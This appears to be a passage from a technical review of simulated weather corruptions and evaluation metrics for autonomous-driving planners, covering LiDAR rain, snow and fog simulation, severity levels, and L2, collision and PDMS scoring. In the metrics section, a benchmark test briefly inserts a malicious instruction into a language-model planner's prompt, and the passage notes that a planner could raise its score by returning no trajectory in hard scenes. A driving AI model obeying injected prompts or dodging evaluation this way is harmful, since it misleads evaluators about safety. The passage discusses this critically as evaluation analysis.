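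LISA seems to delete too many points. It sets the detection threshold at the power returned by a surface with a reflectivity of 0.9 at the scanner's maximum range, which Kilic and colleagues take to be 120 metres. The return from a dark car with a reflectivity of 0.1 falls below this threshold beyond 40 metres, even in clear air. If a real scanner had recorded that car at 60 metres, LISA would delete nearly all its points in even the lightest drizzle. Hard rain would shorten the 40-metre limit only to about 38 metres, so the rain rate hardly matters for dark objects. These deletions could be one reason detectors lost more accuracy on LISA's rain than on real rain in Kilic and colleagues' tests.

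LISA simulates snow in much the same way, with particle sizes suited to snowflakes. Its fog version is simpler and leaves out individual particles. That version deletes distant points without adding false ones, whereas the fog simulation by Hahner and colleagues moves points and deletes none. Two benchmarks that both test "fog" could therefore give a planner quite different point clouds.

### Snowfall, flake by flake

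LISA treats every particle's return separately, as if the pulse had no length. A real pulse produces an echo several metres long, so the echoes from two nearby flakes overlap and add up. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) simulates this overlap.

For each of the scanner's lasers, their code scatters snowflakes at random over a flat disc around the car. It treats the flakes as opaque balls that never overlap and finds the ones each beam hits. Each flake blocks the part of the beam's width that it covers, except where a nearer flake already blocks it. The remaining light reaches the object. The code adds up the echoes from the flakes and the object, then reports the distance of the highest peak in the combined signal.

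Several flakes can therefore hide a car together even when none of them could do so alone. A flake 3 millimetres wide at 15 metres, where the beam is 45 millimetres wide, blocks a fifteenth of the beam. With a reflectivity of 0.9, it returns about 0.00027 on the earlier scale. The car at 30 metres still returns 0.00031, so the scanner reports the car. If a second such flake is next to the first, their combined echo is 0.00053 and the car's falls to 0.00029, so the scanner reports a point at 15 metres instead.

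A beam that misses every flake keeps its original point. LISA instead dims all points according to their distance, as if the snow were a thin fog. The flake-by-flake method is more realistic, but the flat disc exaggerates how much light each flake blocks, because a flake that spans a fifteenth of a round beam's width covers only 1/225 of its area.

Physical methods also depend on guesses about the hardware. Hahner and colleagues modelled Velodyne's 64-laser scanner in both their fog and snow simulations, but assumed a pulse width of 20 nanoseconds for fog and 10 for snow.

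#### Wet roads

Snow and rain leave a film of water on the road that acts partly as a mirror. It reflects the laser pulse forwards, away from the car, so less light returns. Hahner and colleagues found in their snow study that wet roads were the main cause of missing points on the road surface.

To simulate a wet road, the code fits a plane to the ground, selects the points within half a metre of it, and calculates the angle at which each beam hits the road. It then mixes the reflectivities of dry and fully wet asphalt. The share of wet asphalt is the water depth divided by the depth of the road's texture, which the code sets to 1.2 millimetres, so a road with 0.6 millimetres of water counts as half wet. If a point's new intensity is below the scanner's noise level, the code deletes the point. Distant road points disappear first, because the beam hits them at a shallow angle and their returns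 are already weak.

RoboDriveBench lists no wet-road setting, so the road stays dry in both the LiDAR and camera data for its simulated storms. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark for LiDAR perception, includes wet ground as a separate corruption.

### RoboDriveBench's LiDAR settings

| Corruption | Method | Setting | Easy | Mid | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Fog simulation by Hahner and colleagues | α, per metre | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
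| Rain | LISA | Rain rate, mm per hour | 0.20 | 1.5625 | 7.29 |
| Snow | LISA | Snowfall rate, mm per hour | 0.20 | 1.5625 | 7.29 |
| Brightness | 2-metre Gaussian noise | Share of points | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Motion | Gaussian noise in the car's pose | Rotation; translation | 0.02; 0.002 | 0.06; 0.006 | 0.10; 0.010 |

Liao and colleagues give the rain and snow rates without a unit, but LISA takes rates in millimetres per hour. The table has no row for darkness because a LiDAR scanner emits its own light.

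All these values match levels 1, 3 and 5 of the five-level scales in Dong's supplement. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still tests detectors on the same 27 corruptions. RoboDriveBench uses LISA's snow on nuScenes, but the original benchmark used it only for KITTI and Waymo and used another method for nuScenes.

### Removing, adding and deforming points

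Liao and colleagues also write that their LiDAR corruptions involve point reduction, outlier injection, non-uniform scaling and local deformation, but they give no strengths for these operations. "Reduction" and "injection" may describe the weather simulations, since LISA deletes and scatters points. None of the listed settings deliberately scales or deforms the point cloud. Other benchmarks define such operations as separate corruptions, and *On the Robustness of 3D Object Detectors* (Albreiki, 2022) groups them by whether they remove, add or alter points.

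**Point reduction** can be spread across the scan or concentrated in clusters. Dong and colleagues' "density decrease" corruption deletes between 6% and 30% of the points at random, to imitate the gaps common in real recordings. Their "cutout" removes 2 to 10 compact clusters, each containing 2% of the scan's points, to represent a puddle or another area that returns no light. If a pedestrian 30 metres away has 10 points, random deletion at the highest level would leave about 7, probably enough to show that something is there, but a cutout could remove all 10. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) can also remove whole laser beams, which leaves horizontal gaps.

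**Outlier injection** adds points where there is no object. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) adds 0.1%, 5% or 50% extra points, spread evenly through the space around the car. This imitates weather poorly because, as Kilic and colleagues note, only drops close to the scanner return enough light to register, so the false points should be concentrated there. Many are instead far away, where a planner might mistake a few for an obstacle. To simulate "crosstalk", in which one car's scanner picks up another's pulses, Dong and colleagues shift up to 2% of the existing points with 3-metre Gaussian noise instead of adding new ones.

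**Non-uniform scaling** multiplies an object's length, width and height by different factors. **Local deformation** changes the shape of part of the scene. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes scaling, shearing and free-form bending among its 25 corruptions. These operations represent unusual vehicles, such as stretched limousines, on which a detector trained on ordinary cars may fail. The strongest scaling by Dong and colleagues lengthens a 4.5-metre car by 20%, to 5.4 metres. Their strongest shear can shift a point 1.5 metres up the car's side by 45 centimetres relative to its base.

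Deforming an object can change the best path, a drawback for testing planners that simulated fog and snow don't have. If the code stretches the car ahead about its centre, the car's rear bumper moves 45 centimetres closer. The test still compares the plan with what the human driver did behind the original car, so a planner that correctly brakes a little earlier would lose points.

### Strong light

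Sunlight contains infrared light at the wavelengths that LiDAR scanners use. When the sun shines into the receiver, it adds noise to the signal, and the scanner may miss the real return or record a false one. RoboDriveBench calls this "brightness" and simulates it by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres to a small share of the points. The hard setting moves 1,500 points in a scan of 30,000.

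Real sunlight would affect the points in the sun's direction. Dong and colleagues describe their simulated sunlight this way in their paper, but their supplement specifies only the share of points affected. Liao and colleagues also specify only the share. If the code picks points from the whole scan, it spreads the noise too thinly, and most points below a low sun stay accurate.

A timing error moves a point along its beam, because the scanner still records the pulse's direction correctly. If the code adds noise to all three coordinates, it also moves points sideways and vertically, typically by about 3 metres in total. Some would end up beneath the road, where a real scanner would rarely place them. A planner could learn to ignore these points more easily than realistic false points above the lane.

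### Motion error

A spinning scanner needs time to complete a turn, and the car keeps moving meanwhile. At 20 rotations per second and a speed of 15 metres per second, the car travels 75 centimetres during one scan. MathWorks, the software company, explains in its documentation that the scanner nevertheless treats all points as if it had measured them from one place, which distorts the scan. Software corrects the distortion with the car's pose (its position and orientation), which it estimates from GPS and motion sensors. This step, called motion compensation, moves each point p to

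p′ = Q·p + t

where Q is a rotation matrix and t is a shift in metres. Any error in the pose moves the points to the wrong place. RoboDriveBench's motion corruption adds Gaussian noise to Q and t.

The size of this error depends on the units, and neither Liao and colleagues nor Dong's supplement states them. The entries of a rotation matrix are sines and cosines, which have no unit. For small angles, an error of 0.02 in a sine corresponds to a rotation of 0.02 radians, or 1.1 degrees. A point at distance R then moves sideways by about R times the angle:

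30 m × 0.02 = 0.6 m

At the mid and hard settings, the same point moves 1.8 and 3.0 metres. These distances assume an error of one standard deviation, which about a third of random draws exceed. A lane is roughly 3.5 metres wide, so a car 30 metres ahead shifts by about half a lane at the mid setting and by most of a lane at the hard setting. If the settings' values were in degrees, the point would move only 1, 3 and 5 centimetres.

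The detection benchmark results suggest that the larger figures are correct. CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, scored 67.3 out of 100 on clean nuScenes data and 27.7 with pose noise at these strengths. When Dong and colleagues instead moved every point independently by 2 to 10 centimetres, its score fell only to 58.1. Pose errors of 5 centimetres or less at 30 metres would be very unlikely to lower the score so much further. Checking the released code would show which figures are correct.

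The translation noise barely matters by comparison. If t is in metres, even the hard setting typically shifts the scan by a centimetre in each direction, which is less than the range accuracy Kilic and colleagues assume for a scanner.

If the code adds separate noise to each of the nine entries in Q, the result is no longer a pure rotation. An error of 0.02 on the diagonal stretches the scan by 2% along one axis, so a point 30 metres away along that axis moves another 60 centimetres. This may be the "non-uniform scaling" that Liao and colleagues mention.

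*MultiCorrupt* simulates motion blur by moving each point by its own random amount. This makes surfaces fuzzy, but a car's points stay centred on the right spot. A pose error, by contrast, can place the car in the wrong lane while leaving its shape sharp. The pose error is likely to be worse for a planner, because nothing in the scan indicates that the car's position is wrong.

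## Severity levels and their relation to real weather

A severity level is a label for a fixed set of simulation parameters. In the ImageNet-C code, for instance, level 3 fog has a thickness of 2.5, which has no unit, and a set smoothness. Whoever writes the code decides how strong each level is. Xie and colleagues chose RoboBEV's levels to challenge the models without entirely destroying their performance, so "hard" fog in RoboBEV is fog in which detectors still partly work. It doesn't correspond to any particular visibility.

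A level can be severe because it depicts rare weather, because it removes a lot of information from the data, or because it does a lot of harm to the plan. Planner tests measure the harm, which is the added error

D(c, s) = E(c, s) − E₀

Here E(c, s) is the planner's average L2 error (its distance from the human driver's path) under corruption c at level s, and E₀ is its error on clean data. If levels were comparable across corruptions, D would be similar for every corruption at the same level. If the levels were evenly spaced, D would grow by similar amounts from one level to the next.

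### Level 3 fog and level 3 snow

Liao and colleagues built a planner called RoboDriveVLM alongside their benchmark and report its results at every severity level. The full model combines cameras with LiDAR and radar, but a camera-only variant isolates the effect of the image corruptions. On clean images, this variant's error is 0.43 metres, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The table gives its error in metres under each corruption.

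| Corruption | Easy | Mid | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Darkness | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Snow | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Rain | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Motion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Mid fog and mid snow both use the image library's severity 3, but the fog adds 0.13 metres to this planner's error and the snow adds 0.05. Even easy fog harms the planner more than hard snow or hard rain.

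UniAD, tested in the same benchmark, shows the opposite pattern. Averaged over the three levels, snow adds 0.39 metres to its error and fog only 0.15. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared snow, fog and brightness changes, and found that snow caused the largest average degradation across six models. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) found snow the most damaging camera corruption for eight networks that draw road maps from images. No single rescaling of fog levels to snow levels can fit all these results, because the harm depends on what each network uses from the image.

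Even complete camera failure affects end-to-end planners differently. According to *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, UniAD then detects nothing, while ST-P3 reports objects that aren't there.

The severity level also doesn't specify where in the image a corruption falls. Guo and Song placed glare or a dirty patch on the lens either over the nearest hazard or at the same height on the far side of the image. Covering the hazard changed the planned path, but the same degradation on the far side did not. Duration matters too, since a corruption that affected only the latest frame had little effect on safety when the earlier frames were clean. A severity level for glare or a lens obstruction means little unless its position is also given, though this isn't a problem for whole-image effects such as fog.

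### Uneven steps

The severity levels are irregular, and error also rises unevenly from one level to the next. In fog, the camera-only planner's error rises by 0.11 metres from clean to easy, 0.02 from easy to mid and 0.19 from mid to hard. Darkness and brightness affect error almost identically at the easy and mid levels, but at the hard level darkness raises it to 0.89 metres and brightness only to 0.61.

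Averaging over the severity levels hides how much of the error comes from the hard level. The average error in darkness is 0.65 metres, but no level produced an error close to that. The hard level accounts for more than two thirds of the error that darkness adds and more than half of what fog adds. Collisions also increase most at the hard level. The collision rate is 0.18% on clean data, 0.24% in mid fog and 0.25% in mid darkness, but it rises to 0.39% in hard fog and 0.45% in hard darkness.

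An equal-weight average also treats the three levels as equally common, which they aren't in real weather. Suppose that 70% of foggy driving took place in easy fog, 25% in mid and 5% in hard, with the same shares for darkness. The weighted averages would be 0.56 metres for fog and 0.54 for darkness, so fog would become the more harmful of the two. Both these shares and the equal ones are assumptions, not measurements.

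#### When more corruption does less harm

In rain, the camera-only planner's error falls from 0.53 metres at mid severity to 0.52 at hard, which is probably noise. The collision rate also falls, from 0.23% to 0.22%, but each corruption test has 5,689 frames, so this difference is less than one frame.

DriveVLM, a language-model planner that Liao and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, shows a clearer reversal. Its error is 0.69 metres on clean images and 0.79, 0.78 and 0.75 as the rain gets heavier. Its collision rate rises slightly, from 0.44% to 0.47% and 0.48%, so the plans get closer to the human's path but no safer. The error may fall because dense streaks merge into an even haze, which disrupts planning less than a few distinct streaks do. DriveVLM also receives the car's path over the past two seconds and may rely on it more when the images are poor. Liao and colleagues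 give no error bars, so the fall could also be due to chance.

Some levels may be hard to tell apart. *DRIVE-C* (2026) describes a baseline model that predicts a score called GSHI for driving images with 12 types of corruption at five levels. The predicted score changed steadily from level 1 to level 5 for only six of the 12 types. It fell clearly as motion blur increased but stayed nearly flat for snow. The model may be weak, or the snow levels may look nearly the same. Either way, a higher level number is poor evidence that a network receives noticeably worse data.

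### Camera fog and LiDAR fog at one level

Severity levels are harder to define for a planner that uses both cameras and LiDAR, because each level must set the weather for both sensors. RoboDriveBench pairs fog levels 1, 3 and 5 from the image library with LiDAR fog that corresponds to visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 metres. The camera settings do not correspond to physical visibilities, but the contrast they leave in the image can be compared with the contrast that real fog would leave at the attenuation coefficient α used for the LiDAR.

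If we ignore the patchiness of the fog layer and assume that the brightest pixel is white, the share of contrast that survives in the camera image is

k = (1 − g) / (1 + c)

where g is the opacity of the grey layer and c the thickness of the fog layer. ImageNet-C's thicknesses at levels 1, 3 and 5 are 1.5, 2.5 and 3. Easy fog therefore leaves 0.9/2.5, or 36%. In real fog, the share would be exp(−αd) at distance d.

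| Level | Simulated camera fog, any distance | Real fog with the LiDAR's α, 10 m | 30 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| Mid | 20% | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| Hard | 13% | 55% | 17% | 3% |

At the easy level, a car 30 metres ahead keeps about a third of its contrast in the camera image, as it would in real fog with a visibility of about 88 metres. The LiDAR data depict a visibility of 600 metres, at which the car would keep most of its contrast. The same calculation gives the camera a visibility of 56 metres at the mid level, against 150 for the LiDAR, and 43 metres at the hard level, against 50. The two sensors therefore roughly agree about a car 30 metres away only at the hard level. From easy to hard, visibility halves for the camera but falls to a twelfth for the LiDAR.

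This mismatch favours planners that use LiDAR. In easy fog they receive a badly degraded image and a nearly intact point cloud, a combination that real fog wouldn't produce. The mismatch may also help explain why the camera-only planner loses so much accuracy at the first fog step, although contrast alone can't explain the larger loss from mid to hard. A better simulation would use one value of α for both sensors and take the distances for the camera equation from the LiDAR points.

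The severity levels for rain and snow are also inconsistent. From mid to hard, the density of the camera's rain streaks doubles, while the LiDAR rain rate rises nearly fivefold. The hardest LiDAR rain, 7.29 millimetres per hour, is moderate by the usual meteorological scale, on which heavy rain starts at about 7.6. The benchmark uses the same number for hard snow. If it refers to melted water, as rates in snow physics usually do, it would mean roughly seven centimetres of fresh snow an hour, which is an exceptional snowstorm.

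For motion, the two sensors don't even share a cause, since the images get a zoom blur and the point clouds a pose error.

### At what strength a plan breaks

Researchers can measure how strong a corruption must be before the plan becomes unacceptable, rather than how much error a chosen severity level adds. This gives a threshold in the corruption's own units, such as metres of visibility, which doesn't depend on which severity a benchmark labels "mid". Haohua Que and Handong Yao take this approach in *When Does Corruption Break the Plan?*, due to appear at the WACV computer vision conference in 2027. Their benchmark, DriveDegrade, measures how much degradation released camera-only planners tolerate.

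*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language-model planners, bases its main test partly on the corruptions that Que and Yao found most damaging. The main test consists of blur, dimming, motion blur, JPEG compression and noise, and a secondary set contains fog, rain, snow and overexposure. At the strengths chosen, however, most planners lost more points on the secondary set than on the main one. A ranking of corruptions by damage depends on the strengths tested. So does a ranking of planners, since two that were almost equal under slight blur differed clearly under strong blur.

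Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, calculate thresholds for Alpamayo R1, an open-weight driving VLA with 10 billion parameters. They added random noise to the camera images of 1,996 real driving clips at four strengths, with standard deviations σ of 10, 30, 50 and 70. The threshold is the largest σ at which the average error stays within 15% of the clean error:

σ* = max { σ : E(σ) < 1.15 · E₀ }

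σ* was 50 over all clips and for keeping in lane and following another vehicle, but 70 for passing, turning right, stopping at signals and crossing intersections. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out enough to remain recognizable in noise, while following a car requires a continuous estimate of its distance. They conclude that a single limit is needlessly strict for some situations.

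The difference between 50 and 70 is uncertain. For the clips with a scenario label, the error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre over the limit of 2.209. The model's true threshold is therefore probably just below 70, but the test had no setting between 50 and 70. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled the clips, the threshold for stop signals was 70 in only 56% of the samples. Measuring a threshold precisely requires closely spaced strengths around the breaking point, and most benchmarks have three or five levels in total.

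Which settings the planner passes also depends on the tolerance. With a 15% limit, the camera-only RoboDriveVLM would pass easy and mid snow and easy rain, but fail every other condition even at the easy level. With a 50% limit, it would fail only hard fog and hard darkness. With a 22% limit, or about 0.525 metres, it would fail mid rain but pass hard rain. A workable definition therefore has to require the planner to pass every weaker setting as well.

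The threshold at which a planner starts to fail does not show how severe its failures are beyond that point. Alpamayo R1 writes a short explanation with each plan, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted the cases in which a corruption changed that explanation into six bands by how far the path moved. The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but its failures there were more often severe, with 11.8% of these cases in the two worst bands compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. The bands measure distance between paths, and the researchers had no data on whether the changed paths would have caused a crash.

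The study gives no threshold for fog, which it tested at only two settings, 0.3 and 0.7. It also calls this parameter α. If α were an attenuation per metre, 0.3 would mean a visibility of 10 metres, so it is more likely an opacity. Thresholds from different fog tests won't be comparable either until the tests use a shared physical unit.

### Simulated and real weather

The best evidence that simulated weather resembles real weather comes from LiDAR object detection. Hahner and colleagues tested their fog and snow simulations on Seeing Through Fog, a dataset that includes labelled scenes in real fog and snowfall. Mario Bijelic and colleagues recorded it over thousands of kilometres of winter driving in northern Europe. Training on simulated fog slightly improved detection in real dense fog, and training on simulated snow improved detection in real snowfall without lowering accuracy in clear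 weather.

These experiments show that the simulations are useful for training, but benchmarking requires more accuracy. A detector can learn from simulated fog to ignore false points near the scanner even if the simulation produces far too many of them. In a benchmark, the performance a planner loses in simulated fog should predict what it loses in real fog, or planners should at least rank in the same order in both. The comparison by Kilic and colleagues comes closer to testing this, and in it LISA's rain was harsher than real rain.

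No matched comparison of simulated and real weather appears to exist for planners. Fu and colleagues leave naturally degraded scenes to future work. Guo and Song used real rain and night recordings but added glare and lens obstructions to them, so their experiment tests whether those effects persist in bad conditions, not whether simulated rain behaves like real rain.

Such a comparison is hard to set up. Scoring a planner on the rainy and dry drives in nuScenes would mix the effect of rain with differences in roads, traffic and speed. Repeating one route in different weather would remove some of these differences, but the other road users would still vary. Researchers can record the same parked cars with and without fog in a fog chamber, which would give nearly perfect pairs for checking the sensor data but little real driving to plan. The most practical first step might be to measure visibility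 during real foggy drives, simulate the same visibility on clear recordings of the same route, and check whether several planners rank in the same order on both.

### What sensor corruption leaves out

Even a perfect simulation of the images and point clouds would reproduce only part of bad weather. The road surface changes as well. A car travelling at speed v needs a braking distance of about

d = v² / (2μg)

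where g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the friction between tyres and road. At 15 metres per second, the car stops in about 16 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7), 23 metres on a wet road (μ = 0.5) and 57 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.2). A plan that brakes for a stationary car 30 metres ahead would work on the first two surfaces and end in a crash on the third. The corruption test would give it the same score in all three cases, because it compares the plan with a drive on the original road.

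Snow also settles on the road, and *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* attributes snow's strong effect to this covering, which makes road markings unrecognizable. The usual overlay of falling flakes hides the markings only in patches, while real snow can cover every lane line for days after the snowfall ends. A planner could therefore pass the simulated test and still be unable to find its lane on a snow-covered road in clear weather.

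Bad weather also changes how other people behave. Drivers slow down and leave larger gaps, some pull over, and pedestrians under umbrellas may look around less before crossing. The corrupted recordings don't include these changes because they were originally made in clear weather.

Most tests change only the camera images or point clouds, so the planner still receives a perfect ego state, which a real storm might make unreliable. On a slippery road, for example, spinning or locked wheels can give a false speed reading. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* partly addresses this by combining motion blur with errors in GPS position and heading.

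### Crashes in reduced visibility

Field evidence comes mainly from an investigation of Tesla by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 to examine crashes that happened in reduced visibility while Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), was active. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla started removing forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021.

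By July 2026 the case had become an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. It covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal and another causing an injury, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the US site Electrek. In the crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA had asked Tesla to hand over, by 12 August, material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) repeated the same figures on 5 December and mentioned no outcome, but it is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence of the case's status.

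The investigation makes it plausible that poor visibility contributes to real crashes, but it can't show how much. The nine crashes don't give a crash rate, because 3.2 million is the number of cars covered, not the distance they drove in fog or glare. NHTSA selected the crashes for their poor visibility, so they can't be used to tell whether the system crashes more often in such conditions than in clear air. A human was also supposed to be supervising each car, and may have prevented many other crashes or reacted late in these. The nine cars may have run different software versions. Unlike in a corruption benchmark, nobody can replay the same moments in clear weather.

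Of glare, fog and dust, RoboDriveBench directly simulates only fog. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the alert that warns drivers when visibility has degraded the system from red to yellow and removed its sound. For a system that relies on human supervision, detecting when visibility is too poor for the cameras may prevent more crashes than planning a slightly better path through the fog. Neither L2 error nor collision rate measures how well a system detects this.

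## Measuring how much a trajectory gets worse

Most published results on corrupted driving data still use L2 error and collision rate. Each is calculated in several ways under the same name, so two laboratories can test the same planner on the same clean images and publish different numbers.

### L2 error

On nuScenes, a plan usually consists of six positions, half a second apart. The L2 error of a plan at time t is the straight-line distance between the planned position (x, y) and the human driver's position (X, Y):

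e(t) = √((x − X)² + (y − Y)²)

Researchers average e(t) over all test frames, then report a value for 1, 2 and 3 seconds and the mean of the three. There are two ways to calculate those values, which *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) sets out side by side. UniAD's code takes the error at the stated moment (the endpoint rule). The code for VAD and for ST-P3, an older planner, averages all the errors up to that moment (the running-mean rule). At 2 seconds, this gives

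endpoint: L2 = e(2)

running mean: L2 = (e(0.5) + e(1) + e(1.5) + e(2)) / 4

Suppose the error grows by 0.2 metres at every step and reaches 1.2 metres after 3 seconds. The endpoint rule gives errors of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, with a mean of 0.8. The running-mean rule gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 metres at the same times, with a mean of 0.5.

*MOVER* (2026) calculates that the running-mean rule weights the six steps in the ratio 11:11:5:5:2:2. The last position therefore gets 1/18 of the total weight, compared with 1/3 under the endpoint rule. As a result, a corruption that mainly worsens the end of the planned trajectory looks much milder under the running mean.

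Under either rule, the average can hide rare large errors. If 99 plans are off by 0.4 metres and one by 8.4 metres, the mean is only 0.48 metres. The nuPlan benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), therefore also counts misses. Over a 3-second horizon, a plan is a miss if its largest error exceeds 6 metres.

### Why UniAD scores both 0.66 and 0.94 metres

Liao and colleagues report an L2 error of 0.66 metres for UniAD on clean data, while *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports 0.94. Neither paper states which rule it used for UniAD, but *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists UniAD's results under both rules.

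| Source | Rule | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* | Running mean | 0.69 m | 0.12% |
| Liao and colleagues | Unstated | 0.66 m | 0.13% |
| *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* | Endpoint | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* | Unstated | 0.94 m | 0.29% |

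The averaging rule almost certainly explains the gap, since both the L2 errors and the collision rates match. The values at each horizon also fit. The 0.94 is the mean of 0.44, 0.88 and 1.51 metres, each about 8% below the endpoint errors of 0.48, 0.96 and 1.65 metres that *GraphAD* (2024) reports for UniAD. The small remaining differences could come from different model weights or test frames. For example, *MOVER* notes that only 5,119 of the 6,019 nuScenes validation frames have a complete 3-second future.

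Even a single paper can mix the two rules. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports that the planner SparseDrive has an error of 1.13 metres on clean data in the noise test and 0.63 metres in severe fog. For this model, the noise test uses the endpoint rule and the fog test uses the other, so a reader who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that fog nearly halves the error.

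### Collision rate

To calculate the collision rate, the evaluator places a box the size of the ego vehicle at each planned position. The evaluator then checks whether this box overlaps the box of a recorded vehicle or pedestrian at that moment, as *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes. The collision rate at time t is the share of frames with an overlap. Researchers then apply either the endpoint or the running-mean rule, as for L2 error.

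The checks themselves also differ. UniAD's version includes only vehicles, according to *ActiveAD* (2024), so a plan that hits a pedestrian counts as safe. *OmniScene* (2025) corrects two other flaws in older checks, which rounded positions to a coarse grid and ignored the direction the car was facing. Accounting for direction barely changed AutoVLA's clean collision rate in Guo and Song's tests (16.0% with it, 16.1% without), but the car was driving straight in most of their scenes.

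### MCL2 and MCC

RoboDriveBench reports how much each measure grows relative to the planner's own clean result. Liao and colleagues call the two ratios mean corruption L2 (MCL2) and mean corruption collision (MCC):

MCL2 = (corrupted L2 / clean L2) · (1 + invalid outputs / samples)

MCC = (corrupted collision rate / clean collision rate) · (1 + invalid outputs / samples)

The corrupted values are averages over the three severity levels. A result of 100% means that the corruption made no difference.

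The last factor is a penalty for language models that return no usable trajectory. These models write their plans as text, and sometimes the text contains no coordinates that the evaluator can read. L2 error and collisions can't be computed for those frames, so the averages leave them out. Without a penalty, a planner could improve its score by failing to return a trajectory in the hardest scenes.

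The penalty is weak because it can at most double the ratio. In one test, Liao and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction into the prompt, and RoboDriveVLM returned 2,916 unusable outputs, about half the total. Its collision rate on the remaining frames fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, and its MCC was 101%, which indicates almost no change. Fu and colleagues instead give every invalid output a PDMS of zero, so the same failure would roughly halve the score.

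The published ratios also don't quite follow the formula. OpenEMMA, another language-model planner, gave 51 invalid outputs on clean data, and its ratios fit a penalty that counts only the invalid outputs beyond those 51. The ratios also fit 5,869 samples per test, although the paper gives 5,689. The paper probably swapped two digits, since its stated total of 64,559 predictions is 11 times 5,869. Both discrepancies have little effect on the weather and motion results, because no planner gave more than 64 invalid outputs in any of those tests.

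### When a ratio misleads

Under motion corruption, UniAD's collision rate rises from 0.13% to 1.18%. This gives an MCC of 908%, but the absolute increase is only 1.05 percentage points, or about one extra collision per 95 plans. OpenEMMA's rate falls from 0.58% to 0.54%, for an MCC of 93%, but it already collided more than four times as often as UniAD on clean data.

OpenEMMA is still safer than UniAD under motion corruption. In fog, their collision rates are almost equal, at 0.57% for OpenEMMA and 0.56% for UniAD, but their MCCs are 100% and 431%. A planner can have a good MCC simply because it drives badly in clear weather.

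The 1.18% needs some caution because Liao and colleagues also give UniAD's L2 error under motion as 1.18 metres. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, and they don't publish UniAD's results by severity level, which would settle the question.

#### How many frames are behind 0.13%

A collision rate of 0.13% over 5,689 frames equals about seven frames, which would be the number of colliding plans if each one overlapped another road user at all six positions. Under the running-mean rule, however, a plan that collides only at the last position counts as one eighteenth of a frame. *GraphAD* reports that 0.71% of UniAD's plans collide at the 3-second mark, which would be about 40 frames here. The 0.13% therefore probably comes from a few dozen frames, most of which count only in part. Neighbouring frames often show the same parked car half a second later, so there are fewer separate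 encounters than colliding frames.

If the clean result is treated as a simple count of seven, the true average could plausibly be about 3 to 14, which gives a rough range of 0.05% to 0.25% for the clean rate. Even if the 1.18% were exact, the MCC could be anywhere from about 470% to 2,400%, while the increase would stay between 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points. The rise is much too large to be chance, but the 908% figure is imprecise. *MOVER* treats all differences in nuScenes collision counts as showing only a direction, which seems wise for small differences.

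### PDMS

NAVSIM's score combines five terms, each between 0 and 1:

PDMS = 100 · NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the plan causes a collision with another road user. Hitting a static object gives 0.5.
- **DAC** (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, relative to what a rule-based reference planner achieves.
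- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if at any point the car would soon hit someone, assuming that everyone kept their current speed and direction.
- **C** (comfort) is 0 if acceleration or jerk exceeds set limits.

A safe, comfortable plan with a progress of 0.85 scores 93.75. If fog makes the planner more cautious and progress drops to 0.6, the score falls to 83.3. If progress stays at 0.85 but the plan comes too close to the car ahead and loses the time-to-collision (TTC) term, the score falls to 52.1.

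NC and DAC multiply the rest of the PDMS, so a small shift in the path can reduce the score to zero. Suppose the clean plan keeps the car's right side 20 centimetres inside the road edge, and fog moves the path 30 centimetres to the right. The L2 error changes by at most 30 centimetres, but DAC becomes 0 and the PDMS falls from 93.75 to 0.

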